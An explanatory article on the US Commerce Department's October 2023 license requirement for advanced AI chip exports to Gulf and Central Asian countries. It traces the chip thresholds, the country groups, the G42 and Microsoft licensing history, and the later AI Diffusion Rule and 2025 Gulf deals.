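# The October 2023 US license requirement for AI chips bound for the Middle East and Central Asia

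## Chip export controls before October 2023 and the first limits on Gulf sales

In October 2023 the US government announced that exporters would need a license to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries that had not previously faced a published requirement, including the Gulf states and the Central Asian republics. Shipments to China and Macau already required a license. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods and on "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. BIS wanted to stop diversion to China, meaning the transfer of legally exported chips to a buyer or country that could not have received them directly. By November 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had won a partial exemption, and BIS had formally restored and lengthened the country list after abandoning a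 broader worldwide rule.

### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require an exporter to start by classifying the item. The Commerce Control List assigns each type of controlled good a number and one or more reasons for control. Since October 2022, advanced AI chips have been classified as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. The exporter then checks whether a reason for control applies to the destination. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave both numbers two reasons: "regional stability", which at first applied only to China, and "anti-terrorism", which applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea. A seller of Nvidia's A100, then a leading data center chip for AI, therefore needed a license to ship it to Shanghai or Tehran, but did not need one for Dubai on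 these grounds.

An item that otherwise needs no license can still require one because of who the buyer is or how the buyer plans to use it. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a license to supply them. As an example of a restriction based on use, the 2022 rule required a license for many items if the exporter knew that they would go into a supercomputer in China.

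BIS can also tell a single company that particular shipments need a license, through a notice known as an "is informed" letter. Under the 2022 rule, BIS may do this when it sees an unacceptable risk of a restricted use or of diversion to one. If officials give the notice orally, they must follow up in writing within two working days. The notice goes to the company, so the public may learn of it only when the company tells its investors.

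BIS sorts countries into groups so that it doesn't have to name every country in every rule. According to *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Group D:1 covers countries of national security concern, D:4 covers those of concern for missile technology, and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain favored countries. The groups played only a small part in the 2022 chip controls, which named China directly. In October 2023 BIS used them to choose which other countries to add to the controls.

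A license requirement obliges exporters to ask BIS for permission, and how close it comes to a ban depends on how BIS reviews the applications. The 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for most applications to send AI chips to China, so exporters could expect a refusal. Under a presumption of approval, exporters can expect a license unless BIS finds a reason to refuse. BIS can also review applications case by case, with no presumption either way. Even an approval may come too late or with too many conditions. Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) warned investors that a license might carry conditions that the company or its customers could not accept. BIS allows some shipments without an application under license exceptions, but it left very few of these open for AI chips. One covered replacement parts for equipment that had reached its location lawfully.

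### How US law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. A finished chip can go from Taiwan to Shenzhen without passing through the United States, so a control on goods leaving the United States would not cover it. BIS controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which makes certain foreign-made goods subject to the EAR because they were produced using American technology.

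The foreign direct product rule that BIS wrote for advanced computing in 2022 has two tests, both of which must be met. First, the chip must perform at the level of 3A090, and it must either be the "direct product" of specified US technology or software or come from a plant that is itself such a product or whose major components are. Second, someone in the transaction must have "knowledge" that the chip is going to China, by itself or inside a computer or other equipment. If both tests are met, a Taiwanese shipper needs a US license, as an American one would. BIS also drew up a model certificate that companies along the supply chain can use to show that they have checked.

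A companion provision targeted 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. BIS reasoned that conventional controls would not have kept many supercomputer parts from those organizations, because the parts rely on US technology but are made in other countries. In 2022, the advanced computing version still had a narrow reach. A chip shipped from Taiwan to a Gulf buyer met the destination test only if the seller knew that it would go on to China.

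### The October 2022 rule and its extension to Macau

BIS released the rule on October 7, 2022, and the chip controls took effect two weeks later. They covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) gives the interconnect limit as 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, exceeded both limits.

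BIS restricted the chips because of how the Chinese military could use them. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate, to run autonomous systems, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of civilians. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian research and industry to defense, made it hard for exporters to tell harmless buyers from military ones. This helps explain why the new controls applied to the whole country. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told The Wire China that this broke with the earlier practice of restricting sales to listed companies and military users. He thought the rule was commercially narrow, affecting about one percent of global chip sales, with limits set at roughly the state of the art in early 2020. BIS expected the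 new chip requirements to add about 1,600 license applications a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first changed the rule on January 17, 2023, when it extended the same controls to Macau, a special administrative region of China that the EAR treat as a separate destination. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cited Macau's constitutional position and the "potential risk of diversion" of goods from there to China. BIS also pointed to heavy Chinese investment in a semiconductor zone in Macau. The diversion argument does not depend on how the added place would itself use the chips, so BIS could apply it to any country from which chips might travel on to China, as it did for dozens of countries nine months later.

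### Ways around the rule by mid-2023

Nvidia found the most important way around the rule, and it was legal. The rule covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, so the company could keep the processing power and lower only the interconnect speed. It did this with the A800 and H800, which it made for Chinese customers. The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. CSIS describes the A800 as a top seller in China before October 2023. Allen judged that the slower interconnect did not seem to hinder Chinese AI developers much, and he noted that the internet company Tencent had reported a stock of A800s and H800s large enough for several years. The rule therefore left China able to openly buy large numbers of chips similar to those it was meant to withhold.

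Chinese companies also bought restricted chips through intermediaries. CSIS reports an accusation that SenseTime, an AI company with a unit on the Entity List, bought banned components this way. Chinese companies could also buy through foreign subsidiaries, because the 2022 chip controls depended on where the goods were sent and did not cover a Chinese company's branch in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), which the agency later extended to cover the 2023 rules, says the new rules should prevent purchases through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

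There was less evidence on particular transit countries. CSIS singled out Kyrgyzstan, where the chip trade had risen abnormally from a small base. But that trade covered chips in general, and some of the increase may have been chips bound for Russia.

The scale of smuggling is harder to estimate. CSIS, citing the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, reports that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory and smaller businesses obtained restricted chips through smuggling. Manufacturers have limited knowledge of this trade. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, said in its annual report for 2024 that its products are sometimes sold outside authorized channels on a "gray market", where the risk of resale to prohibited users is higher.

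CSIS adds that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China, but it gives no source, date or method for the number and does not define which chips it counts. The total presumably includes A100s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until the late summer of 2022. Readers could easily mistake it for a count of smuggled chips, because CSIS mentions smuggling by smaller businesses in the same sentence. Without separate figures for lawfully sold and smuggled chips, the estimate is of little use for measuring evasion.

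The last route was to rent time on a data center abroad, which the 2022 rule did not cover because it controlled the movement of chips. According to CSIS, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which was on the Entity List, rented access to A100s through third parties. BIS acknowledged the problem in October 2023 and asked for public comment, but did not change the rule to address it. Remote access matters particularly for the Gulf because a data center there could serve Chinese customers while every chip stayed at its licensed location.

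The cases that CSIS describes show that Chinese buyers were looking for indirect ways to get chips, but none of those cases runs through the Gulf. They therefore support restricting Gulf sales less strongly than proof of diversion from the Gulf would have.

### The August 2023 notices

The first sign of limits on Gulf sales came in Nvidia's quarterly filing of August 28, 2023. The company disclosed that the US government had imposed an additional licensing requirement on some A100 and H100 products for "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries or customers. The government had notified it of the requirement during the quarter that ended on July 30.

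Nvidia played down the effect on its sales, saying in a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post that the requirement "doesn't affect a meaningful portion of our revenue". The longer quotation in DigiTimes shows that another phrase cited in several reports, no "immediate material impact", referred to further export restrictions, "if adopted", and not to the notice Nvidia had already received. Nvidia's sales figures allow only a rough check of the revenue claim because they did not break out the Middle East. AGBI, a Gulf business publication, reported that 13.9 percent of the company's $13.5 billion in quarterly sales, or about $1.9 billion, came from all countries other than the United States, China and Taiwan. Some Gulf demand could also have been counted under Taiwan or the United States, since a buyer may order its servers from a supplier there.

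The evidence for AMD is weaker. According to OODA Loop, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had received an "informed letter" with similar restrictions. AMD did not immediately respond to questions.

The Commerce Department responded on August 31, when a spokesperson said that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East", as Fox News and many other outlets reported. Al-Monitor's *US denies it had 'blocked' AI chip sales* (2023) noted that the department had not directly addressed the license restrictions. The denial and Nvidia's disclosure can both be true, since a company that must apply for a license may still get one. Reuters reporter Stephen Nellis wrote that neither company had said whether it had been refused a license, and that the department would not discuss letters to individual firms. Outsiders therefore did not know which countries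 the license requirement covered or how BIS would judge applications.

The 2022 controls on China had followed the same sequence. Nvidia and AMD each disclosed new license requirements for sales to China in August and September of that year, and the general rule followed in October. According to AGBI, officials told Nvidia at the time that the aim was to keep its products from military users in China. Nvidia gave no reason for the 2023 notice, which it disclosed seven weeks before the public rule.

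Demand was one reason the Gulf stood out in 2023. Gulf governments were spending on AI at a scale few others outside the United States and China could match, and Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute had released its own large language model, Falcon, that spring. Verdict, a technology news site, wrote of thousands of orders for Nvidia chips and attributed them to talks between China and the UAE on AI cooperation, but domestic AI ambitions explain the orders at least as well.

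The other was likely buyers' ties to China, above all those of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. During the pandemic, G42 set up a testing laboratory with the Chinese genomics company BGI and ran local trials of a vaccine from China's state-owned Sinopharm. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had raised G42's work with China when Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House that June. American officials feared that the company could pass US technology to Chinese firms. G42 later broke with its Chinese suppliers. The June meeting took place in the same quarter as the notice to Nvidia, but neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department named G42 in August, and any link between the meeting and the notice is a guess.

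## Chips, countries and review policy in the October 2023 rule

BIS released the chip rule on October 17, 2023, and it took effect on November 17. The rule lengthened the country list, changed which chips need a license, and applied the requirement to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. BIS also issued two other rules on October 17. One tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and the other amended the Entity List, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts* (2023).

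### Which chips need a license

Nvidia had stayed within the 2022 limits by lowering only the interconnect speed of its A800 and H800, so BIS dropped interconnect speed from the definition of a controlled chip. The 2023 definition uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

TPP combines the number of calculations a chip can do with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

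MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. Manufacturers count this step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why an exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, where the chip skips zeros.

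Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors counts, meaning the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips. The rule sorts chips into two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
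| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia's published speed for the A100 is 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent above the upper limit. The die measures 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 6.0. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of roughly 15,800, and its 814-square-millimeter die gives a density of about 19. Both chips fall in the top tier on either test. The A800 does too, because Nvidia had left its processing speed unchanged.

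The density test is meant to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut the A100 design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0, so it would stay in the top tier. The rule does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, however dense they are.

CSIS's summary of the rule gives 2.92 as the upper density limit in the third row of the table, but the rule sets it at 5.92. If the limit were 2.92, the controls would not cover a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 3.

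BIS created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for the less powerful data center chips in the second tier. An exporter could use it for a Gulf buyer without notifying BIS, provided that neither the buyer nor the use was military. For a sale to China, the exporter had to give BIS 25 days' notice, and BIS could refuse. In April 2024 BIS added another exception for less sensitive transactions, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

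The rule exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers if their TPP was below 4,800. Those at or above that level needed a license but qualified for the same exception, which mattered mainly for the most powerful gaming cards. For a Gulf data center, the license requirement therefore applied mainly to the top tier of chips, which are the most useful for training large AI models.

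### Which countries the rule covers

BIS used existing country groups to define where the requirement applies. A country is on the list if it belongs to Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless it also belongs to one of the favored groups, A:5 and A:6. With the groups as they stood in October 2023, that comes to 45 destinations, or 43 without China and Macau. Emily Benson of CSIS also reported 43 additional countries that month.

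| Group | Countries added | Starting point for review |
|---|---|---|
| D:4 (missile technology), but not D:1 or D:5 | Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Approval |
| D:1 (national security), but not D:5 | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Moldova, Mongolia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam, Yemen | Approval |
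| D:5 (US arms embargo) | Afghanistan, Belarus, Cambodia, Central African Republic, Cuba, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe | Denial |

All six Gulf monarchies are on the list because they are in D:4, and all five Central Asian republics because they are in D:1. Israel is also in D:4, but the requirement does not apply to it because it is in A:6 as well. The figure of 43 slightly overstates the change, since exporters already needed a license for Iran, Syria and North Korea on anti-terrorism grounds.

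The groups do not fit this purpose well. The US government put Saudi Arabia and the UAE in D:4 because of concerns about missile technology, which have little to do with whether a local company would resell AI chips to China. BIS acknowledged the groups' origins in the rule but justified the wider list by the risk of diversion. Because the list is based on these groups, it includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are not obvious markets for AI data centers. It leaves out Malaysia and Singapore, two centers of the Asian electronics trade, because neither was in D:1, D:4 or D:5, so an independent dealer in Kuala Lumpur could still buy H100s without a license, while one in Dubai could not.

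Reusing the country groups had a practical advantage, since exporters already checked their shipments against them. It also meant that BIS did not have to explain why it had chosen each country.

### What counts as a shipment

BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to the same countries, so from November 2023 a controlled chip shipped from Taiwan to a Gulf buyer needed a US license even if the seller did not expect it to be sent on to China. The provision also applies anywhere in the world if a company takes part in the sale, for example as purchaser or end user, and the company or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country.

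The requirement covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, so it still applies after the chips arrive. A Saudi company that bought H100s would need permission to sell them to another company in Riyadh, unless the original license already allowed it.

BIS also now requires exporters to put the control number of these chips and computers on the commercial invoice and, for 3A090, to state the tier. Foreign companies had asked for this kind of labeling. A buyer can see from the invoice that the goods are under US control, and would find it harder to claim not to have known this after reselling them.

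### How BIS judges an application

The rule gives two starting points for shipments to the listed countries. BIS presumes approval if the destination is outside D:5 and is not Macau. It presumes denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and also for any company that has its headquarters there or whose ultimate parent does. Take a US supplier that wants to sell H100 servers to three different customers:

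- **A Saudi-owned firm in Riyadh.** The supplier needs a license because Saudi Arabia is in D:4. BIS presumes approval.
- **A Chinese-owned firm in Riyadh.** The supplier needs the same license, but BIS presumes denial because the parent company is in China, a D:5 country.
- **A Chinese-owned firm in Germany.** Germany is not on the list, and a German-owned buyer would need no license. The supplier needs one here if it knows that the servers are for a company with a Chinese parent.

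The requirement in the German case comes from a separate end-use section of the regulations, which has its own review policy. The presumption of denial for the Riyadh subsidiary does not automatically apply to the German case, because BIS wrote it for shipments to listed countries. Akin Gump notes that BIS changed the end-use section's review policy in April 2024.

This headquarters test closes the gap that had let Chinese companies buy through foreign branches. It also covers some sales the country list misses, such as those to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, which is not listed. But the test depends on the exporter's knowledge, and ownership can be hard to trace. BIS asked for comments on how to define these companies and on whether exporters could get the information they needed.

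The test is based on ownership, not on other ties to China. An Abu Dhabi company that had Chinese suppliers and research partners, as G42 did, would still start with a presumption of approval. Officials worried about such ties would have to raise them during the application review. The published policy was therefore mild for Gulf buyers, and the rule's effect depended on how willing BIS was to depart from that policy.

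### Why BIS widened the rule

BIS wrote that it had learned of weaknesses in the 2022 controls from press and other public reports, public comments and the intelligence community. Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and using and operating data centers outside China that contained such chips. BIS feared that more of them would set up servers in other countries to train AI models that the controls were meant to prevent.

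These findings directly support the headquarters test. BIS had in mind cases like a Chinese cloud company opening a data center in Germany, though it did not name a country. The longer country list has a different rationale. A ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies would not stop a locally owned dealer from reselling chips to China, and BIS said it wanted to impair diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China.

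That description suits the UAE better than most of the other countries on the list. But BIS did not name any country through which chips had reached China when it explained the change, or estimate how many chips had arrived that way. It may have had classified evidence, but outsiders could not tell from the rule whether the Gulf was a known route or a likely future one.

BIS expected the new license requirements to produce about 200 applications a year. It also forecast 3,000 notifications a year under the new exception for less powerful chips, mostly for trade with China. Because the 2022 rule had led to fewer applications than predicted, BIS left its overall estimate for license applications unchanged. The forecast gives a rough idea of the paperwork but little indication of the volume of trade, since one application can cover a few servers or a whole data center.

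### Industry's response

Nvidia told investors on the day the rule was released that it did not expect a meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand was strong worldwide. On October 23 the government told the company that the requirements applied immediately to its main data center chips, including the A100 and H100, which left it less time to adjust than the rule had provided. Nvidia's annual report for that fiscal year listed Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam among the affected countries. AMD also told investors that it needed licenses to ship some of its AI accelerators to China.

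Nvidia also warned that it might have to move some operations out of the listed countries. BIS had anticipated part of this problem and issued a temporary general license, valid until the end of 2025, that let companies continue to assemble, test and distribute controlled chips in those countries. The license applied only if the company doing the work had no headquarters or parent in a listed country and the chips were for customers outside those countries. A US-owned plant in Vietnam could therefore keep testing chips for American customers, but a Vietnamese-owned plant could not use the license.

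The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, objected to the general approach. It warned in a statement quoted by CSIS that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm the US chip industry without improving security, because foreign customers would look for other suppliers. It asked the government to coordinate more closely with allies.

Commenters on the 2022 rule had already made this argument. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that disadvantage US companies, and that it had kept the controls as focused as it could. It also planned to propose the chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Commenters also warned that foreign manufacturers would design American technology out of their products. BIS answered that it was watching for this but would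 not narrow the foreign direct product rules.

The reply about focus is more convincing for the chips than for the countries. The thresholds cover only a small class of powerful processors, whereas the country list includes 43 states because they belong to groups drawn up for other reasons. The presumption of approval softened this for 22 of them, including all the Gulf states. The association's concern remained, because a Gulf buyer who has to wait for an American license has a reason to consider a supplier who needs none. But few suppliers could offer a comparable chip in October 2023, and Nvidia's confidence about demand suggests that it saw no immediate threat.

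Other commenters had complained about complexity and short notice. BIS said it had simplified the chip calculation, but it defended acting quickly, saying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Gulf buyers had a further reason to complain, because the 43 sets of comments BIS had received were on the 2022 controls, which did not apply to the Gulf, and BIS issued the longer country list as an "interim final rule", which can take effect before the agency has considered comments on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later extended the comment deadline from December 18, 2023, to January 17, 2024, two months after the requirement had begun.

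### Transshipment and cloud access

Within days of the rule's release in October 2023, CSIS analysts predicted that the longer country list would make transshipment to China "significantly more difficult". They based this forecast on the rule's design. A license application lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave, but a smuggler could switch to an unlisted country or get through the review by lying about the end user. Both CSIS analyses therefore stressed enforcement, and Benson at CSIS added that success would depend on allies' cooperation.

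CSIS found a clearer gap in cloud computing. The headquarters test stops a Chinese company from buying H100s for its own data center in Germany, but not from renting H100s in someone else's data center. A Saudi-owned data center could in principle receive its chips under the presumption of approval and then rent them to Chinese customers, unless BIS had prohibited this in the license conditions.

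BIS shared this concern. In its request for comments, it asked cloud companies whether they could identify customers developing large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and whether they could comply with a requirement to verify customers' identities. It did not write a specific control on remote access until 2026.

BIS also invited proposals for a technical alternative. In its example, a manufacturer would sell a set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly with one another but at only one gigabyte per second with anything outside the set. The buyer could train small or medium-sized models but would struggle to combine many sets to train a very large one. BIS suggested that it could exempt such products from the controls if the limit was hard to defeat. For Gulf buyers, a hardware limit would have replaced a judgment about their country and partners, but in October 2023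 BIS was only asking for public comment on the idea.

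## Licenses and deals in the Gulf from November 2023 to December 2025

### Delays and approvals in 2024

BIS's formal policy started from a presumption of approval for Gulf buyers without a Chinese parent. Six months after the requirement took effect, Hawkins and King (2024) reported for Bloomberg in *US Officials Rein In AI Chip Sales to Middle East* (May 30) that officials had slowed licenses for large shipments by Nvidia and AMD during a national security review of AI in the region. AJOT's reprint, *US is slowing AI chip exports to Middle East by Nvidia, AMD*, adds that the review had no clear end date and that officials had not defined a large shipment. Officials wanted a strategy for chips abroad that covered who would run and secure the data centers. One concern was that Chinese companies could use American chips remotely through data centers in the Middle East, a problem BIS had left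 open in October 2023.

The slowdown was consistent with the written policy, because the presumption of approval set no deadline for a decision and BIS officials could delay a large order without refusing it. There is no public count of approvals and refusals for Gulf buyers. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it had been "one of the few companies" to obtain licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration. The company was promoting its own compliance work, but the statement fits Bloomberg's account. Smaller orders may have received licenses more easily, since officials were concentrating on high-volume sales.

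The delays also strained US relations with the UAE. The CSIS paper *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published in early 2025, draws on a visit to the country in late 2024. Emirati officials said during the visit that they accepted the security case for the controls but resented how Washington applied them. One objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors" in Country Group D:4, and another wanted a road map for moving to a better group. A Microsoft representative said that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, was exploiting the slow approvals to win back Emirati customers.

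### G42's break with its Chinese suppliers

The best-documented case is G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company whose work with China had worried US officials before the rule. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei, which had supplied servers for its data centers, according to Fortune (2023). He told the Financial Times that "we cannot work with both sides."

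In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The committee's published summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), accuses Xiao of links to a network of companies that supported China's military-civil fusion. In its *Statement on the New York Times article*, G42 "categorically" denied the allegations and wrote that since 2022 it had followed a strategy of not engaging with Chinese companies. That date is hard to reconcile with a G42 representative's later statement to CSIS that the company had sold its stakes in the Chinese technology firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023.

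Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that Gallagher welcomed the sales when news of them emerged in February 2024. But in July, Bloomberg reported that the stakes had gone to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. CSIS concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment.

The evidence that G42 removed Chinese equipment is better. The company told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei machines. Both companies had an interest in saying so, and a G42 representative conceded that much of the equipment had already lost value.

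### Microsoft's investment and the first licenses

In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, received a seat on G42's board. According to Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates*, the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal. That June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

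The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between companies, drawn up in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says it binds them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer identity checks. CSIS, citing the news site Semafor, says the deal barred G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and required it to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. Contractors for the US Defense Department tested the data centers for breaches that China could exploit.

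Opposition in Washington continued despite these terms. In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Michael McCaul, asked the administration for a classified briefing on the deal, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

The first known license for the partnership came in September, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). It covered a UAE data center that Microsoft itself operated. Microsoft had to keep out anyone working for an organization on the Entity List or based in China, as well as personnel from other countries under a US arms embargo. It also could not let people from those countries use the chips to train AI models. That condition closed part of the remote access gap, but only at this site.

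Microsoft's Biden-era licenses for the UAE covered less than a tenth of the capacity planned for it. Microsoft says the licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, or about 6,800 H100s measured by TPP. G42 and its data center subsidiary Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft, and CSIS's estimates of what each site could hold add up to 80,000 to 90,000 H100s.

### The validated end-user program for data centers

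In the autumn of 2024, BIS offered a faster route, described in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024). It would vet a data center once and then let US exporters supply it under a general authorization, instead of reviewing every shipment. The program was open to data centers in any country where these chips needed a license, except countries in group D:5, so operators in the Gulf and Central Asia could apply.

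The application requirements in the Federal Register (2024) went well beyond ordinary customer checks. An operator had to list its current and potential customers and disclose its dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export control lists. It had to describe its physical security and cybersecurity, its rules for staff access, and how much computing power each type of use would need. It also had to show how it would keep prohibited vendors out of its supply chain, which would be very difficult for any company still using Huawei equipment. The US government expected the host government to give assurances about the safe use of the technology, and four US departments took part in the review.

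An approved operator had to accept on-site inspections and report to BIS twice a year on its chips, its customers and how those customers used the computing power. BIS could cap the computing power sold to customers of concern and could revoke the operator's status. The operator needed separate permission to resell the chips abroad. In return, it would no longer have to wait for a license for each order.

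Emirati officials told CSIS that the program was a promising step toward predictability. BIS expected only about ten applications. *Commerce Considering Country-Specific Chip Export Caps* (Friedland 2024) reports that the administration was also discussing limits on how many chips each country could buy, particularly in the Persian Gulf.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have changed

Those limits appeared in January 2025 in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS extended the license requirement for the top tier of chips to the whole world, then exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries and territories. The strict policy for Macau and D:5 countries did not change. Everyone else, from Abu Dhabi to Almaty, would have had four ways to obtain chips:

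| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user, for companies from the US or the 18 allies | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power in any one country | Depends on the company |

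The H100 figures are each limit divided by the chip's TPP of about 15,800. BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave suitable assurances. It set the limits for national validated end users about a year behind the computing power it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

The change would have helped small buyers. A university in Kazakhstan needed a license for even one H100 under the 2023 rule, but under the new rule it could have bought up to 1,700 a year directly from an exporter, with certification and notice to BIS. Large Gulf projects would have faced tighter limits. The 2023 rule set no ceiling on quantity, but under the new rule the chips for Microsoft's three planned sites alone would have exceeded the UAE's basic allocation, so the company would have needed validated status to fill the sites. The worldwide requirement would also have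 covered Malaysia and Singapore, which were not on the 2023 country list.

Exporters never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind it. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance on Huawei ICs* pointed out that BIS did not immediately change the regulations, so the EAR still contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS was not enforcing. Exporters went back to the 2023 country list.

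### The May 2025 agreements

President Trump toured the Gulf that week. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg report, called the proposed deal with the UAE a "sea change" in US policy. The preliminary agreement would let the UAE buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. Data centers run by US companies would receive 400,000 of them and G42 the other 100,000. The AI Diffusion Rule's basic allocation for the UAE had been equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years, not counting chips for validated data centers.

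The main project in the Gulf deals was a five-gigawatt data center campus in the UAE, led by G42 with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia also signed agreements, with the state-backed company Humain as the main buyer.

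A framework agreement did not replace the license requirement, and the licenses came slowly. Microsoft says it received the year's first license for the UAE in September, four months after the president's visit. The license covered GB300s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, equivalent to 60,400 A100s. In October, Middle East Eye reported approvals worth billions of dollars for the UAE. Citing Bloomberg, it said the initial license included no chips for G42. It also cited an earlier Wall Street Journal report that US officials wanted to deny G42 direct access.

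### The missile allegation and the November licenses

On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported a much more serious allegation against G42. According to its unnamed sources, US intelligence had learned in 2022 that the company had given Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. Two sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 rejected the report as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

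The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, acknowledged in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the report was unconfirmed, but still urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and revoking existing licenses. The alleged transfer took place before G42 announced its break with Chinese suppliers and did not involve AI chips. If true, the report would make G42's assurances harder to trust, but it is not evidence that chips had leaked from the Gulf.

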